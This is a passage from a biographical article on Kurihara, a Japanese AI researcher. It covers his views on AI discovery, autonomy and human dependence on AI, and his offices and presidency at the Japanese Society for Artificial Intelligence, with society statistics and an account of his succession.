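Kurihara also disagrees with Bengio and colleagues about discovery. They hold that an AI can form hypotheses and design experiments without human-like agency. In a May 2026 article for CISTEC's journal, Kurihara argues that creation needs autonomy. He writes that neither people nor AI systems that learn from data can create something from nothing. In his view, new things come from accidents, such as a failed experiment that turns out to be useful, and from trying something without knowing how it will end.

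Kurihara had earlier distinguished more sharply between people and machines. In a late 2024 interview about *What AI Cannot Do*, reported in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Japan will be a grand testing ground*, he said that AI could answer questions but only people could make discoveries and inventions. That is no longer true in late 2026, since AI systems have found new results in mathematics. His more recent point, that nobody creates something from nothing, applies equally to people and machines, so it does not identify anything only people can do.

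In the same interview he described AI as a tool that could not make decisions and act on its own, and predicted that autonomous AI would certainly arrive. By late 2026 AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing the steps themselves. His prediction was right, but he was wrong about how autonomous AI would be built. In the OMRON essay he had written that AI based only on learning would remain a tool, even if it learned to reason slowly and carefully. Today's agents are built on models that learn from data, yet they meet much of his 2021 definition, since they receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Most still need a person to set the task, so they are not yet the companion that acts unprompted.

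He also hoped that Japan would do well in this field. In 2021 he thought it had fallen far behind the United States and China in machine learning but not in autonomy. American companies now make the leading agents. In 2024 he gave a different reason for optimism. He said that Japanese people grow up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon and will accept autonomous machines more readily than people in Christian countries. Popular characters are weak evidence of how people would treat a real machine at home.

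### Dependence on AI

In 2026 Kurihara warned that relying on AI weakens people's thinking. He was especially concerned about young people, and complained that Japan promotes AI use but hardly discusses where education should limit it.

In the May 2026 article, Kurihara explains how he thinks dependence on AI develops. Every labour-saving technology has a drawback. Cars weaken the legs, and calculators weaken mental arithmetic. People have accepted this because they can do more with the machine than without it. But when they ask ChatGPT to summarise a report or write up the minutes of a meeting, they hand over the work of understanding a long text and finding what different opinions have in common. As they lose practice, they need the AI more, and so hand over more. Kurihara expects a small group to use AI well and most people to become dependent on it to some degree.

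The argument is plausible, but it rests on comparisons with older machines, and he cites no measurements of how AI affects thinking.

His most serious example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify people in Gaza who were likely to belong to Hamas or other armed groups. Kurihara writes that staff at first checked each name, but the lists were long and fairly accurate, so they came to rely on the system and stopped checking. He notes reports that this may have led to more civilian deaths. If so, requiring a person to approve every attack offers little protection once that person stops checking the names.

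Kurihara recommends using AI to supply unfamiliar ideas, which people then connect for themselves. He argues that it can do this better than a meeting of colleagues because people tend to choose colleagues who resemble them, and because it replies instantly, while an idea is still fresh. In the 2024 interview he also advised people to read novels and philosophy, and to use ChatGPT as one member of a group instead of consulting it alone.

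This advice suits a tool that people can stop using, but it is harder to apply to the companion he hopes for, which would watch, predict and help before anyone asked. In 2021 he worried that an AI with a hidden bias could gradually distort how its human partner creates, without the partner noticing, but he did not explain how people could guard against that.

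## Offices and presidency at JSAI

### From research groups to vice-president

Kurihara held posts in JSAI for much of the 18 years before he became its president. According to Keio University, he chaired JSAI's special interest group on knowledge-based systems from April 2006 to March 2010. These systems are programs that draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules. Each JSAI special interest group covers one branch of AI and usually holds a few small research meetings a year.

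In June 2009 he joined the board for two years as the director responsible for these groups, and in that role he started their joint meeting (合同研究会). Groups that normally meet separately hold their sessions in one place over the same few days, so a finance specialist, for example, can hear about work on robot hearing. This is the clearest case of a source crediting Kurihara personally with something at JSAI. The meeting was still running in November 2023, when 14 of the society's 23 groups took part on one of Keio's campuses.

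He was also a senior member of JSAI's editorial committee from April 2007 to May 2012, and its editor-in-chief, with a seat on the board, from June 2014 to May 2016. The committee plans the society's journal, which appears every two months, and handles the research papers in its separate *Transactions*. One editor-in-chief still oversaw both publications in fiscal 2023, but JSAI gave each its own editor in 2024.

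Kurihara became vice-president on 22 June 2022, according to *2024年定時社員総会（第39回）*, JSAI's papers for its June 2024 general meeting. He was responsible for awards, publishing and ethics.

He also chaired the 2023 annual conference, held in Kumamoto and online. It had 948 presentations, up from 736 the year before, and 3,567 participants, up from 3,033. He and Kenji Mase of Nagoya University ran a session there on the theme of his JST research area. In fiscal 2023 the conference brought in 85.4 million yen, against a budget of 63.1 million, and cost 66.9 million. Membership fees brought in less, at 76.9 million.

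As head of the awards committees, Kurihara oversaw the choice of Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo for the society's achievement award. He also chaired the panel for the Field Innovation Award, which he had received for "Paidon". The panel gave a silver award to an IBM team in Tokyo for a large AI model of satellite images.

His publishing committee made less visible progress. It wanted to put the society's 2017 encyclopaedia of AI online, and JSAI budgeted 4.7 million yen for the committee's work in fiscal 2023, but the accounts show no spending. JSAI budgeted 2 million yen for the following year.

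### The ethics committee

In fiscal 2023 Kurihara chaired JSAI's ethics committee, which discusses the effects of AI on society with JSAI members and the public. The committee's nine other members included the science fiction novelist Taiyo Fujii and one member each from the business publisher Nikkei BP and the games company Square Enix.

It is uncertain when he became chair. His duties as vice-president included ethics, but the board member responsible for ethics does not necessarily chair the committee. In Hokkaido University's *JSAI Board of Directors* (2021), a newly elected director describes the job as "Director of Ethics", working with the committee. Kurihara was chair throughout fiscal 2023, and JSAI planned to keep him in the post for fiscal 2024, when he would also be president.

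The committee's best-known subject in this period was generative AI. On 21 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the board approved a message on large generative models. JSAI published it four days later in the society's name, so it is not a statement of Kurihara's personal views.

The society found it harder to settle its approach to military research. In December 2023 the board agreed on how the journal's editors should handle papers related to national security. In February 2024 it heard a report about a call for applications issued by Japan's defence procurement agency. In March it considered an ethics committee proposal for guidelines on how the society should respond to security matters, but postponed a decision. The committee's public notices up to June 2026 include no such guidelines. Kurihara had been writing about the military uses of AI since 2019, but the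 board's minutes do not record what he said in these discussions.

### How he became president

JSAI's members do not vote directly for a president. Under the society's articles of incorporation, the choice has three stages:

1. Every two years, in March, the regular members elect delegates, roughly one for every 25 members and at most 120 in all.
2. The delegates elect the directors at the annual general meeting. There must be at least 15 directors and fewer than 40.
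3. The directors choose the president and up to two vice-presidents from among themselves, by a majority of those present.

JSAI's president represents the society and chairs its general meeting and board. Directors who work part-time, as Kurihara did, receive no pay.

The papers for the general meeting of 28 June 2024 list Kurihara both as an outgoing vice-president and as one of 20 candidates for director. His two-year term was ending, and he had to be a director again before the board could make him president. The list of candidates does not mention the presidency because the delegates were not voting on it.

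The board had in practice settled the choice of president months earlier. On 16 November 2023, a nominating committee made up of the existing directors and auditors, including Kurihara, considered and endorsed a single candidate for next president. The minutes omit the candidate's name, but the plan for the July 2024 issue of the journal, in the same papers, calls Kurihara the "new president" and assigns him part of the opening message.

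JSAI (2025) reports that 102 of the 120 delegates took part in the general meeting, 62 of them by written vote. Kurihara and Motomura, both candidates for director, were also delegates. The new board met the same day, with 30 directors present, and Kurihara's presidency began then.

Under this procedure, members have some control over who sits on the board but little over who becomes president. The presidency would be contested only if the board put forward a second candidate or the directors rejected the one they had endorsed. However, each of the 19 presidents before Kurihara served only about two years.

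### The society from 2024 to 2026

JSAI grew quickly while Kurihara was president. The table gives figures by fiscal year (April to March). The annual conference takes place in May or June, so the 2024 conference was over before he took office, and the first in his term was in May 2025.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at the annual conference | 3,033 | 3,567 | 3,803 | 4,940 |
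| Presentations at the conference | 736 | 948 | 946 | 1,186 |
| People registered for the joint meeting | 957 | 757 | 1,005 | 1,372 |
| Papers at special interest group meetings | 459 | 518 | 602 | 521 |
| Individual members at the end of the year | 5,453 | 5,324 | 5,609 | 6,085 |

Conference attendance rose by 30% and the number of presentations by 25% between the last conference before his term and the first one during it. Most of the extra presentations were posters or belonged to sessions that researchers had organised around a chosen theme. More than half the attendees in 2025 were not members of the society.

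The joint meeting that Kurihara had started as a director grew even faster. Registrations rose by 81% in two years, although 2023 had been a weak year. The number of special interest groups also rose, from 23 in fiscal 2023 to 30 in fiscal 2025. The groups held more meetings in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024 but presented fewer papers.

Membership had been falling before Kurihara took over. It then rose by 14% in two years, and student membership rose by almost a third, from 722 to 956.

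Public interest in AI was growing rapidly, and the conference was expanding before his term, so the president does not deserve most of the credit for these increases. In December 2023, JSAI had also set up a task force to find new ways to serve members, under Tomohiro Ono of KDDI Research, then the other vice-president. Each conference has its own chair and committee, and the directors divide the rest of the work among themselves.

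In his inaugural address on JSAI's website, Motomura lists several newer activities meant to bring in people outside the usual circle of researchers. The society created a Junior/Youth membership category. It also makes videos for YouTube, where it had 1,960 subscribers in early 2024 and 4,370 in January 2026. With the news agency Kyodo News, it produces a monthly series about AI for children, which local newspapers across Japan carry. The series is now in its second year, and readers can scan a code on the page for a fuller explanation on the society's website.

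The Japan AI Cup brought the society's contests together under one name. In fiscal 2023 JSAI had supported four separate competitions, including one run by the AI Alignment Network that asked for scenarios of a future society with superintelligence. The society held two one-day contests under the new name in autumn 2025. JSAI (2026) records 40 people at the first, on 27 September, and 22 at the second, a week later. Both were small compared with the conference, but Motomura hopes that young people who meet there as rivals will push one another to do better work for years afterwards.

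He attributes all these activities to the directors, committee members and staff who ran them, and does not mention Kurihara by name. Some began before Kurihara's term. In fiscal 2023, Motomura himself chaired the committee for one of them, SIAI, a forum that brings students and companies together.

Kurihara's own contribution is clearest in publishing. JSAI's report for fiscal 2025 lists a book that is almost certainly his *AI Ethics* among the society's publications.

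### The anniversary recommendations and the handover

In July 2024, within a month of Kurihara's appointment, JSAI set up a task force to prepare for its 40th anniversary. On 13 June 2026, near the end of his term, the society published recommendations to mark the anniversary (人工知能学会設立40周年にあたっての提言).

JSAI placed the recommendations among the ethics committee's notices, which suggests that the committee helped write them. The notice lists no author, so it is unclear whether Kurihara, who was president at the time and may still have chaired the committee, wrote them. The title does not show what the society recommended.

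Two weeks earlier, the committee had reported the results of its third award for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. It had opened the competition in January 2025. The four winners included a project called "Dialogue for Desirable AI".

The selection of Kurihara's successor followed the same timetable as his own. The nominating committee met on 21 November 2025, again with one candidate for each of the leading posts. JSAI then called its general meeting for 29 June 2026. Under the articles, the terms of directors elected in June 2024 ended when that meeting closed, and the new board could then choose a president. Motomura very probably took over that day, but JSAI's list of past presidents still gives only a starting date for Kurihara.

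Motomura had sat on the board since June 2022, the month Kurihara became vice-president. His address is about the "democratization" of AI, by which he means that anyone, not only a few experts, can use the technology and benefit from it. He wants the same for JSAI, whose recent activities he thinks depend too heavily on particular people. He wants to turn their methods into shared procedures so that newcomers can join in and the work can continue when the organisers leave.

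He also wants more contact among members. One director is studying how to make the society's online platform interactive and how members might create new services and businesses on it. The board is considering a meeting away from its usual setting, with time for longer discussions. Motomura argues that new ideas come from the people who use a meeting place, so a good place alone is not enough.

The address on JSAI's website is now by Motomura, so Kurihara's priorities have to be inferred from his other writing, which is more about what AI should become and how it affects its users than about how a learned society should work. The two men differ most over the spread of AI. Motomura sees wider use as an opportunity for the society to grow and hopes that some ordinary users will eventually lead groups of developers, while Kurihara fears that it will leave most users dependent on AI.

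Motomura hopes that contact between members of different ages and fields will set off "chain reactions of emergence" that produce new ideas. Kurihara's research on interacting agents rests on a similar principle, and the joint meeting he started lets researchers from different groups put it into practice.
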